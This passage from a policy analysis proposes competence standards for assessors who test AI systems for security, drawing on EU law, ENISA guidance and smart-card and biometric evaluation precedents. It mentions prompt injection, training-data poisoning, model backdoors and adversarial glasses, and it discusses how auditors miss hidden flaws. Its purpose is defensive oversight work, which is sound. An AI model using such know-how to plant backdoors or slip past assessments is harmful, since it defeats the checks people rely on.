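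The AI Act's procedure normally applies to such a system. A notified body under that Act can cover both sets of security requirements if an authority has checked that it is competent for both. Article 12(3) makes an exception for products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical and that the provider may assess itself under the AI Act. For those products, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures govern the security requirements instead.

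Software that manages a communications network and contains an AI safety component can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act classes safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk but lets the provider assess them itself. The Cyber Resilience Act lists network management systems as important products, which need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or another recognised specification or certificate. A cybersecurity body may therefore be the only outside assessor to examine the system, and its verdict would help settle whether the system meets the AI Act's security requirements.

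The same kind of body could assess the office gate even if the gate is not high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act classes access control readers, including biometric readers, as important products. If no harmonised standard covers the gate, or if the supplier applies one only in part, a conventional cybersecurity body will probably assess the face-recognition model along with the lock and the network connection. This is the clearest case in EU law where conventional security assessors have to judge a machine-learning system.

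### ENISA's requirements for cybersecurity bodies

*Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, proposes what the staff of notified bodies should know. This advice is meant to make national practice more uniform, but it does not bind the authorities that appoint the bodies. It does not mention AI or machine learning.

ENISA sets separate knowledge requirements for each evaluator and for the team as a whole. Every evaluator must understand cybersecurity principles, product development, common vulnerabilities and risk assessment. Evaluators who examine products must also know about cryptographic mechanisms where their tasks require it. ENISA lists cryptography but not machine learning, and a body preparing for its appointment will train people in the subjects listed.

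ENISA also gives sample profiles for two roles. The alternatives for auditors are there because few people have a degree in cybersecurity.

| Role | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Master's degree in cybersecurity | Two years as a junior auditor |
| Auditor | Master's degree in a related field | Four years, at least two as a junior auditor |
| Auditor | Bachelor's degree in cybersecurity | Four years, at least two as a junior auditor |
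| Auditor | Bachelor's degree in a related field | Six years, at least two as a junior auditor |
| Penetration tester | Master's degree in computer science or electronics, and evidence of training on specific equipment | At least one year of on-the-job training on at least three relevant evaluations |

A person could meet any of these profiles without having trained or attacked a model. Most of the students who failed to poison the bakery's chatbot had the kind of background these profiles favour, though they were short of time and not yet professionals. An employer could not tell from the profiles whether a candidate could do better. ENISA presents the profiles as examples, expects to refine them, and suggests that personal certifications could replace some of the education.

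A strict authority could interpret the requirements to cover machine learning. The team must have technical knowledge of the product it evaluates and of current technology where security may be an issue, and a face-recognition reader is clearly such a product. For audits of a manufacturer's full quality system, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires at least one team member to have experience assessing that product field and technology. ENISA says harmonised standards will add more specific skill requirements.

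The weak point is the person at the body who chooses the team. Before an evaluation begins, this person reviews the application, decides which skills the job needs and estimates how long it will take. ENISA asks them to know the principles of cybersecurity, how organisations manage vulnerabilities, and the terminology and technologies of the client's sector, but not to have hands-on evaluation skills. Someone with that knowledge could look at the gate's application, see a camera, a lock and a network connection, and assign three good conventional testers.

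A body can also bring in a technical expert who does not qualify as an evaluator, as long as an evaluator supervises the work. A machine-learning specialist could join the gate's evaluation that way. The supervising evaluator would have to decide whether the specialist had searched hard enough for vulnerabilities, much as a notified body must judge its subcontractors under the AI Act.

Until more detailed standards arrive, ENISA ties the testing and inspection skills each body needs to the method that body defines for itself. A body whose method contains no test for adversarial examples would therefore not need anyone who can run one. The authority could still object, but only if its staff noticed the omission.

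### Standards for auditors and evaluators

Two international standards from 2025 directly address assessors' competence. ISO/IEC 42006 is for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard for which Microsoft holds its Copilot certificate. It adds requirements for AI, including what auditors must know, to the general rules for auditing management systems. It appeared in July 2025, about four months after Microsoft announced the certificate. It should make audits of AI management better informed, but auditors who follow it still examine how an organisation runs its AI work. They may ask whether anyone tests the visitor assistant for prompt injection but not test it themselves.

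ISO/IEC 19896-3 concerns laboratory evaluators. ENISA, which used it as a source, describes it as setting knowledge, skills and effectiveness requirements for people who carry out Common Criteria evaluations. Evaluation authorities set their own detailed criteria for evaluators but could adopt the standard. It covers competence in one method of evaluation, and an evaluator can be fully competent in that method but still lack the means to test a face-recognition model if the product's requirements do not call for tests against attacks on the model.

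Standards for AI systems affect assessors indirectly, because assessors train for the requirements that their clients must meet. The draft European standard prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is meant to turn Article 15 of the AI Act into requirements that an assessor can check. In July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues still described the standards that the Commission had requested for the Act as pending. Parliament and the Council gave the late preparation of these standards as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Notified bodies are therefore recruiting and training for work whose technical content is not yet settled.

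ETSI, another European standards organisation, has moved faster. Its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, published in 2025 as TS 104 223, address developers and operators and cover data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. They also recommend using independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. This comes closer to recognising the problem than anything in ENISA's list, but it leaves the developer to decide which skills are relevant. A developer who thinks of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection would choose a web tester and believe they had met the recommendation.

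### The Pentagon's contractor assessments

The United States is trying to extend an existing scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. At its second level, many contractors need an outside assessment against 110 requirements that NIST wrote for ordinary information systems, such as limiting access, keeping logs and controlling removable media.

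Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI and machine learning it acquires. The framework must cover risks such as data poisoning and tampering by adversaries, and build on existing schemes such as CMMC. Building on those schemes would make use of many trained assessors and a process contractors already know.

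A CMMC assessor can already check who has access to a contractor's training data, how the contractor logs changes, and whether a former employee's account still works. These checks would help against an insider, such as a clerk at a supplier. They would not reveal a backdoor in a model that the contractor downloaded, and 250 poisoned documents from the open web could pass through perfectly controlled systems. If the Pentagon adds AI requirements without changing assessor training, assessors will be able to confirm that a contractor has a procedure for testing models, but not whether the procedure would find anything.

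## What a competence standard for AI security assessors should require

Evaluators of ordinary hardware and software have twice had to learn specialised attacks, first on smart cards and later on biometric systems. Both times, the industry and its regulators had to decide what evaluators should be able to do and how to check that they could.

### Smart-card laboratories

A bank card proves that it is genuine using a secret key stored in its chip. The card can leak this key even if its software never reveals it, because the chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. An attacker can exploit this in a side-channel attack by recording the power consumption during thousands of encryptions. The attacker then works out what the readings should look like for each of the 256 possible values of one byte of the key, and sees which value fits best. Repeating this for every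 byte gives the whole key. In a fault attack, the attacker uses a laser or a brief change in voltage to make the chip miscalculate, for example so that it skips the PIN check.

An evaluator who only read the code could miss both attacks, because the code may contain no error. They could also miss a poisoned model in the office gate, because the gate's software can still be sound.

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) lists the capabilities a laboratory needs before it evaluates such chips under the EU's Common Criteria scheme. Evaluators must understand semiconductor physics, probability theory and cryptography, and be able to read circuit diagrams. The laboratory must own most of its tools, such as lasers and oscilloscopes, and have unlimited access to the rest. Evaluators must know the published attacks and be able to adapt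 and combine them for the chip they are testing. When they assess software added to a certified chip, they must also develop new attacks or modify standard ones.

Evaluators may leave the most specialised machines to trained operators, but they must understand the physics well enough to direct those operators, because the operators may normally use the machines for something else. A conventional assessor could work with a machine-learning engineer in the same way. The engineer would search for adversarial glasses, and the assessor would need to know enough to tell the engineer that a search limited to tiny changes in every pixel is the wrong one.

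The industry also agreed on which attacks to try. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* describes an informal group of chip and card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers that wanted laboratories to reach comparable results. Slides from the CARDIS (2012) smart-card conference describe a method that rates how hard an attack is by the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, equipment and number of cards it requires, and by whether it requires "open samples", which are chips that give testers more freedom than the cards on sale.

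A similar scale would suit machine learning, with queries in place of cards and access to the weights in place of open samples. It would separate an attack on the visitor assistant that takes one e-mail from an attack on the gate that takes a specialist, a substitute model and a month. But extending the scale takes work. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) describes a group of experts who rate software attacks with the smart-card method. They are still working on how to handle a vulnerability that nobody can show to be exploitable, a problem that assessors of AI systems will often face.

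Under the January 2025 text of the scheme's regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025), a laboratory needs special authorisation from a national authority to evaluate products at the highest assurance level. The authority must at least hold structured interviews and review one pilot evaluation by the laboratory. It then states which product categories the authorisation covers, and its report is open to peer review. According to *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), a presentation from Spain's accreditation body, the accreditation report must also list the evaluation techniques in which the laboratory has proved its competence. The AI Act's codes for notified bodies contain nothing comparable.

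The precedent is encouraging because existing laboratories learned a difficult new subject without giving up the Common Criteria. But they had advantages that AI assessors lack. The main companies could meet in one group, and a chip's circuits stay the same after it leaves the factory, while the gate's supplier retrains the model every few months.

### Biometric evaluators

Holding a photograph up to a face-recognition camera, or wearing a mask of somebody else's face, is a presentation attack. *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989-3, 2020) explains that the Common Criteria do not cover how well a system recognises people or detects such attacks. It therefore adds instructions on how to test with fake fingers, masks and similar objects, which error rates to measure, how many tests to run and how many errors to allow. Evaluators also carry out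 penetration tests with variations on the fakes.

This standard gives evaluators a method and a pass mark, which Article 15 of the AI Act does not, but relying on it for the office gate would still be risky. It describes the fakes as objects that hold copied or faked biometric characteristics. A mask fits that description well, but printed glasses that exploit a weakness in the model fit it poorly, so a laboratory could follow the standard closely and never test them. According to StandICT.eu's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, a revision is under way.

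Accreditors have tested biometric laboratories with deliberately faulty items. Under a 2010 NIST checklist, the laboratory receives an item made to violate a standard in one or more ways. It must find and document the faults and name the requirements the item fails. A laboratory that does badly must correct the problem to gain or keep its accreditation. STQC, India's government testing service, adopted the same exercise in its *Assessment of Biometrics Device Test Lab*.

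These planted faults are breaches of a written standard, which are easier to find than a deliberately hidden backdoor. But the exercise does test whether a laboratory finds faults, which interviews and diplomas cannot show.

### Knowledge for the whole team

A competence standard for AI security should first require everyone who influences the result to have some knowledge of the field. ENISA already separates what every evaluator must know from what the team must know collectively, so the new subjects would fit into its scheme without much difficulty.

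Every member should be able to describe the four vulnerabilities and say where each one enters a system. They should know that passing random tests does not show that a system can withstand inputs chosen by an attacker, that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised queries used against SQL injection, and that a malware scan of a model's files does not check the model's behaviour. The evidence supports this minimum because the known mistakes often come from failing to recognise a vulnerability. Security analysts at the companies that Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular machine-learning libraries could withstand attacks, and David C's colleagues expected to fix prompt injection the same way as SQL injection.

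The requirement should also cover people who don't test the system themselves. The person who prepares the evaluation decides whether the team needs a specialist, and the person who reviews the report decides whether to accept it. ENISA requires the reviewer to know much of what the evaluators know, apart from how to carry out the tests. A reviewer who knows nothing about adaptive attacks could accept 500 failed attempts with one well-known attack template as evidence that the system is secure.

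Nobody has measured how long it takes to teach assessors to recognise and test for machine learning vulnerabilities. A short course may be enough to teach recognition, but Tensor Trust players rarely reused attacks they had only read, so it would be unwise to expect the same course to teach testing.

### A specialist who can adapt attacks

The standard should also require any team that tests a model's behaviour or inspects its weights or training data to include a named specialist who has trained and attacked models. The strongest evidence for this requirement is that an assessor without that experience can run a robustness suite but probably cannot adapt it to attacks that use printed glasses or to an unusual defence.

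Prompt injection is a partial exception. Employees of ordinary security companies wrote some of the winning e-mails in LLMail-Inject, and penetration testers now often report the flaw. A conventional tester who has demonstrated the skill should therefore qualify as the specialist for prompt injection, even without a background in machine learning.

Naming a specialist does not guarantee a good result. The blue team in Taylor's auditing game had developed most of the methods it used, yet it classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase. A job title or a list of courses is weaker evidence of skill than having developed those methods, so the standard should require the specialist to demonstrate skill in adaptive attacks.

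An authority could check this by giving the candidate an assistant whose defence stops all the published attacks but not a modified one already known to the organiser. A candidate who only ran a fixed template, like the one that never worked against GPT-5 Mini, would wrongly judge the system secure and fail the test. The candidate should also have to explain why the attack worked and what would limit the damage, since the client learns little from a wording that worked by luck.

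Candidates should be free to use AI agents, because attackers will. The result then depends on the person and the tools, so the authority should record both. If a laboratory replaces the model behind its testing agent with one that refuses to write attacks, its earlier result is weak evidence of what the laboratory can do now.

### Access that matches the claim

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit of an AI system. An auditor who has the weights can compute stronger attacks, look inside the model and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Access to the training data and development records also lets the auditor examine causes that no query would reveal.

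The case for access is strong for backdoors, where the best available scanner needs the model's files. But more access does not always produce a better answer. It helped Taylor's blue team with only one model, and some cryptographic backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. Giving a laboratory the weights also creates one more copy that a thief could steal.

A standard can deal with this by tying the assessor's access to the claims they want to make. For the office building, the links might look like this.

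| Claim in the report | Access the assessor needs | Who can support it |
|---|---|---|
| No e-mail can issue a pass without the receptionist's approval | The code that issues passes and the assistant's permissions | A conventional tester |
| Hostile e-mails produced a misleading draft in 3 of 2,000 attempts | Queries, and a description of the defences | A tester who can adapt attacks |
| Printed glasses did not open the gate in a stated number of designs and attempts | The weights or a close substitute, and time at the turnstile | A specialist |
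| Only named staff can change the photograph archive | Records, settings and interviews | A conventional auditor |
| A search found no fixed-phrase backdoor in the language model | The model's files | A specialist |
| Nobody has poisoned the training data | No level of access is enough | Nobody |

An assessor without the necessary access would have to leave the claim out. This gives the supplier a reason to grant access, since a buyer can see which claims are missing. A notified body could also cite the standard when it has to justify a request for the weights under the AI Act.

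Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more general version for developers of the most capable models. They describe four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all such developers start at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and say that the upper two are not yet feasible. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could study sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more audits, but the distinction between levels is useful whether or not the market grows.

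### Written limits and expiry dates

Accreditation is a finding that a laboratory is competent and proficient at testing. NIST's *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (2022), the accreditation handbook for US laboratories that test encryption products, states that accreditation "does not imply a guarantee of laboratory performance".

An AI security report should give the version of the model, the access the assessor had, the attacks and tools used, the number of attempts and successes, and the vulnerabilities nobody tested for. For the visitor assistant, the untested vulnerabilities might include backdoors in the language model, which the supplier rents over the internet. Assessors should have to show that they can write such a report, because clients can easily read too much into a pass. Copilot, for example, received a certificate while the EchoLeak flaw was still open.

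Reports on AI systems also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They suggest deep periodic audits of slow-moving matters such as governance, and reviews after events such as a new release. At the office building, the finding about printed glasses would lapse when the face-recognition model was retrained, but the finding that a receptionist must approve every pass would stand until somebody changed the code that requires the approval.

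Assessors should also have to requalify periodically. ENISA (2025) replaced the smart-card scheme's document on rating attacks in December 2025, about 20 months after posting the previous version, even though smart cards are a much older subject than language-model agents. According to the EUR-Lex text, a laboratory's authorisation under the scheme cannot outlast its accreditation, but renewing the authorisation should not require another pilot evaluation. That would be too lenient for AI. A laboratory that qualified in 2022 could have had no experience of attacks on assistants that read e-mail, and a renewal based on interviews might not reveal that gap. Requiring a practical test every year seems reasonable, though there are no data on how fast assessors' skills go out of date.

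The same scheme offers a way to check laboratories between renewals. National authorities must re-examine a sample of at least 4 per cent of certificates each year. If an AI scheme adopted this rule and had a second laboratory repeat the tests, a laboratory whose work supported 25 certificates would have about one checked each year.

### A proficiency test with planted flaws

The most direct check is to give a laboratory systems containing flaws that the organiser has planted, and count how many it finds. Suppose there are ten flawed systems with one flaw each, and a laboratory passes if it finds at least eight. If it finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

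P(pass) = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

There are 45 ways to miss two flaws and 10 ways to miss one. For *p* = 0.5, the sum is 56/1,024, or 5.5 per cent.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Passes at the first attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 70% | 38% | 76% |
| 80% | 68% | 97% |
| 90% | 93% | more than 99.9% |

The test separates poor laboratories from excellent ones but is much less reliable for those in between. It also becomes easier with each attempt, so an organiser who allows retakes should publish how many each laboratory needed. The ten results are not independent either, because a laboratory that relies on a single tool will tend to miss every flaw of the kind that tool misses. They therefore provide less information than ten independent results would.

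A single total can also hide a laboratory's inability to find one type of flaw. If two of the ten flaws are backdoors, a laboratory that cannot find backdoors but finds everything else scores eight and passes. The organiser could instead set a pass mark for each of four vulnerability types, for example four flaws out of five. A laboratory that finds half of all flaws would pass all four parts about once in 800 tries, but one that finds 90 per cent would pass all four only 71 per cent of the time. It is fairer to authorise laboratories for each technique separately, as the smart-card accreditors do, so that a laboratory that fails on backdoors can keep its authorisation for prompt injection and retake only the backdoor part.

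The test also needs sound systems, because a laboratory that reports a flaw in every system would otherwise get a perfect score. False alarms do happen in practice, as when Taylor's blue team wrongly flagged all three honest models in its first phase. Suppose the organiser adds ten sound systems and allows one false alarm. A laboratory with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would pass this part 91 per cent of the time, and one with a 30 per cent rate would pass 15 per cent of the time. A laboratory that finds 90 per cent of flaws and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would pass both parts about 85 per cent of the time.

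A sound AI system is harder to make than a sound web form. Any assistant built on current language models may sometimes follow a hostile instruction, and image models contain natural Trojans that nobody planted. The organiser should therefore define soundness by a claim that can be true, such as "no e-mail can issue a pass", and enforce it with ordinary code. A laboratory that reports an unplanted flaw should get credit if the organiser can reproduce it.

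A few cases should be impossible for the laboratory to resolve. For example, the organiser might provide only black-box access to a model and ask whether it contains a backdoor. The correct answer would be that black-box access is not enough to tell. Such cases would test judgement, which contests hardly measure.

The test would take a lot of labour. Taylor's blue team spent 160 person-hours on five models in its first phase, or 32 hours each. At that rate, 20 systems would take one person 16 working weeks. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of proficiency testing providers* (2023) sets rules for the competence and impartiality of organisers. For this test, organisers would need people who can plant flaws and confirm that they work. They would also have to replace the systems regularly, because laboratories might share the answers. A laboratory will put its best people on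 a test it knows about, so an organiser could get a more realistic result by having a cooperative supplier submit one flawed system as an ordinary job.

A public body could spread the cost. The programme behind the NIST handbook writes a test suite for each approved encryption function and gives accredited laboratories access to the tool that runs it. When it needs a new kind of test, it adds an annex with separate staff requirements, as it did in 2022 for the sources of randomness that encryption relies on. Another annex could cover AI security, although it is much harder to capture an attacker's choices in a fixed test suite than the correct output of an encryption function.

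### Courses and personal certificates

ENISA lists degrees, practical experience, training and personal certificates as four ways to establish competence. Several organisations now offer or describe something relevant to AI security. The useful way to compare these is by whether they test recall or performance.

The NICE framework, the US government's common vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs, includes AI security as an area of competence. It describes abilities to help employers write job descriptions and training providers plan courses, but it doesn't test anyone. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, offers certificates in AI audit and AI security management based on multiple-choice exams. These exams can test the knowledge every team member needs, and an auditor who checks how a supplier controls its photograph archive may need little more, but they cannot show that someone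 can break a defence.

OffSec is known for exams in which candidates break into prepared machines and write a report, which is much closer to what a specialist has to do. CREST, which accredits penetration-testing companies and examines individual testers, could add machine-learning systems to its practical exams. SANS sells a course on penetration testing of AI systems that can give conventional testers the practice they lack, but attending it doesn't show that a tester is competent.

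Even a good practical exam has gaps. Most prepared candidates must be able to finish it in a day or two, which favours tasks on prompt injection over tasks on backdoors. Every task also has a solution, so candidates never have to decide whether a system is sound. A personal certificate could therefore be reasonable evidence when a laboratory hires a specialist, but it should not replace the laboratory's own proficiency test.

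### Mixed teams or a separate profession

Some evidence supports creating a new profession of AI security assessors. The mathematics of robustness and the search for backdoors have little in common with testing a computer network. Stein and colleagues also advise auditors of advanced AI to concentrate on one or two subfields.

The strongest argument against separating machine learning assessment from conventional security assessment is that attacks on real products can combine both kinds of weakness. EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with ordinary faults in the surrounding software, so finding it required someone who understood both parts, or two people who worked together.

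A mixed team with separately authorised techniques is the better choice, and the smart-card laboratories are a precedent for keeping a specialised subject inside an existing system of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the expertise, and an accreditation programme with tiers and specialty endorsements. The weak point is combining the findings. If the lead evaluator cannot judge the specialist's work, the team may report two sets of findings without connecting them. The proficiency test should therefore include at least one flaw that is serious only in combination with another.

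### Shortage, cost and independence

A demanding standard could leave too few laboratories to do the work. *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources*, an article on the trade site Biometric Update, describes BixeLab as one of the few laboratories in the world with US accreditation for biometric testing, an older and narrower field than AI security. If no laboratory qualifies, lawmakers may postpone assessments again or let more suppliers assess themselves, and either would leave clients worse off than a modest standard would.

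Linking requirements to claims reduces this risk. The supplier of a visitor assistant that can only draft passes could buy a design review from a conventional tester instead of hiring a specialist. Specialists could then spend their time on systems whose safety depends on the model's judgement, such as the CV scorer or the office gate.

Governments could also do some of the work. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as regulators in nuclear safety and life sciences do. Their estimate is rough and covers much more than security, but it suggests that a government cannot fill the gap by hiring a few experts.

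Many people who are skilled at attacking models work for the companies that build them, or recently did. Stein and colleagues cite research on financial auditing to argue that private auditors do poor work when they share interests with the company they audit, but note that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between industry and auditing. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company cannot seek out a lenient auditor, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

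Long waiting periods would worsen the shortage. If half of the available specialists had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year ban would halve the supply. A narrower rule would bar specialists from assessing a former employer's systems, or systems they helped build, and require their other ties to be published. This would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but not a general sympathy with the industry. That sympathy is a good reason for the reviewer to come from a different background.

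A planted-flaw test also helps with independence. An auditor who wants to please clients can write a vague report that nobody can prove wrong. A score of three out of ten is harder to explain away, provided the authority publishes it and the laboratory's clients did not design the test.

### Tests that do not exist

Developers and standards writers can object that a standard cannot require a test that nobody knows how to perform. The objection is serious for backdoors in language models, which Reese and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. If a standard required laboratories to find every backdoor, honest laboratories would refuse the work and the others would issue meaningless certificates.

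The objection is much weaker for the other requirements. Tests for adversarial examples exist, as do adaptive attacks on assistants and ordinary reviews of permissions. Even for backdoors, a laboratory can run existing methods and report what they would miss. It is reasonable to expect a specialist to run Microsoft's scanner when the model's files are available, and to write that the scanner was not built to find triggers based on topic or tone.

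A competence standard can therefore keep two lists. The first would contain the tests that a laboratory must be able to perform, and the proficiency test would cover these. The second would contain questions that no test can yet answer, and assessors would have to recognise these and decline to certify an answer. An expert group like the smart-card one could move items from the second list to the first as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues plan for the same situation by recommending pilot audits at the two levels of assurance that are not yet feasible.

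Keeping the second list unbiased will be hard, because suppliers would want it long and laboratories would want it short. The group that maintains it would need members who benefit from neither, such as public agencies that buy AI systems, and a rule that every entry must be reviewed by a set date.
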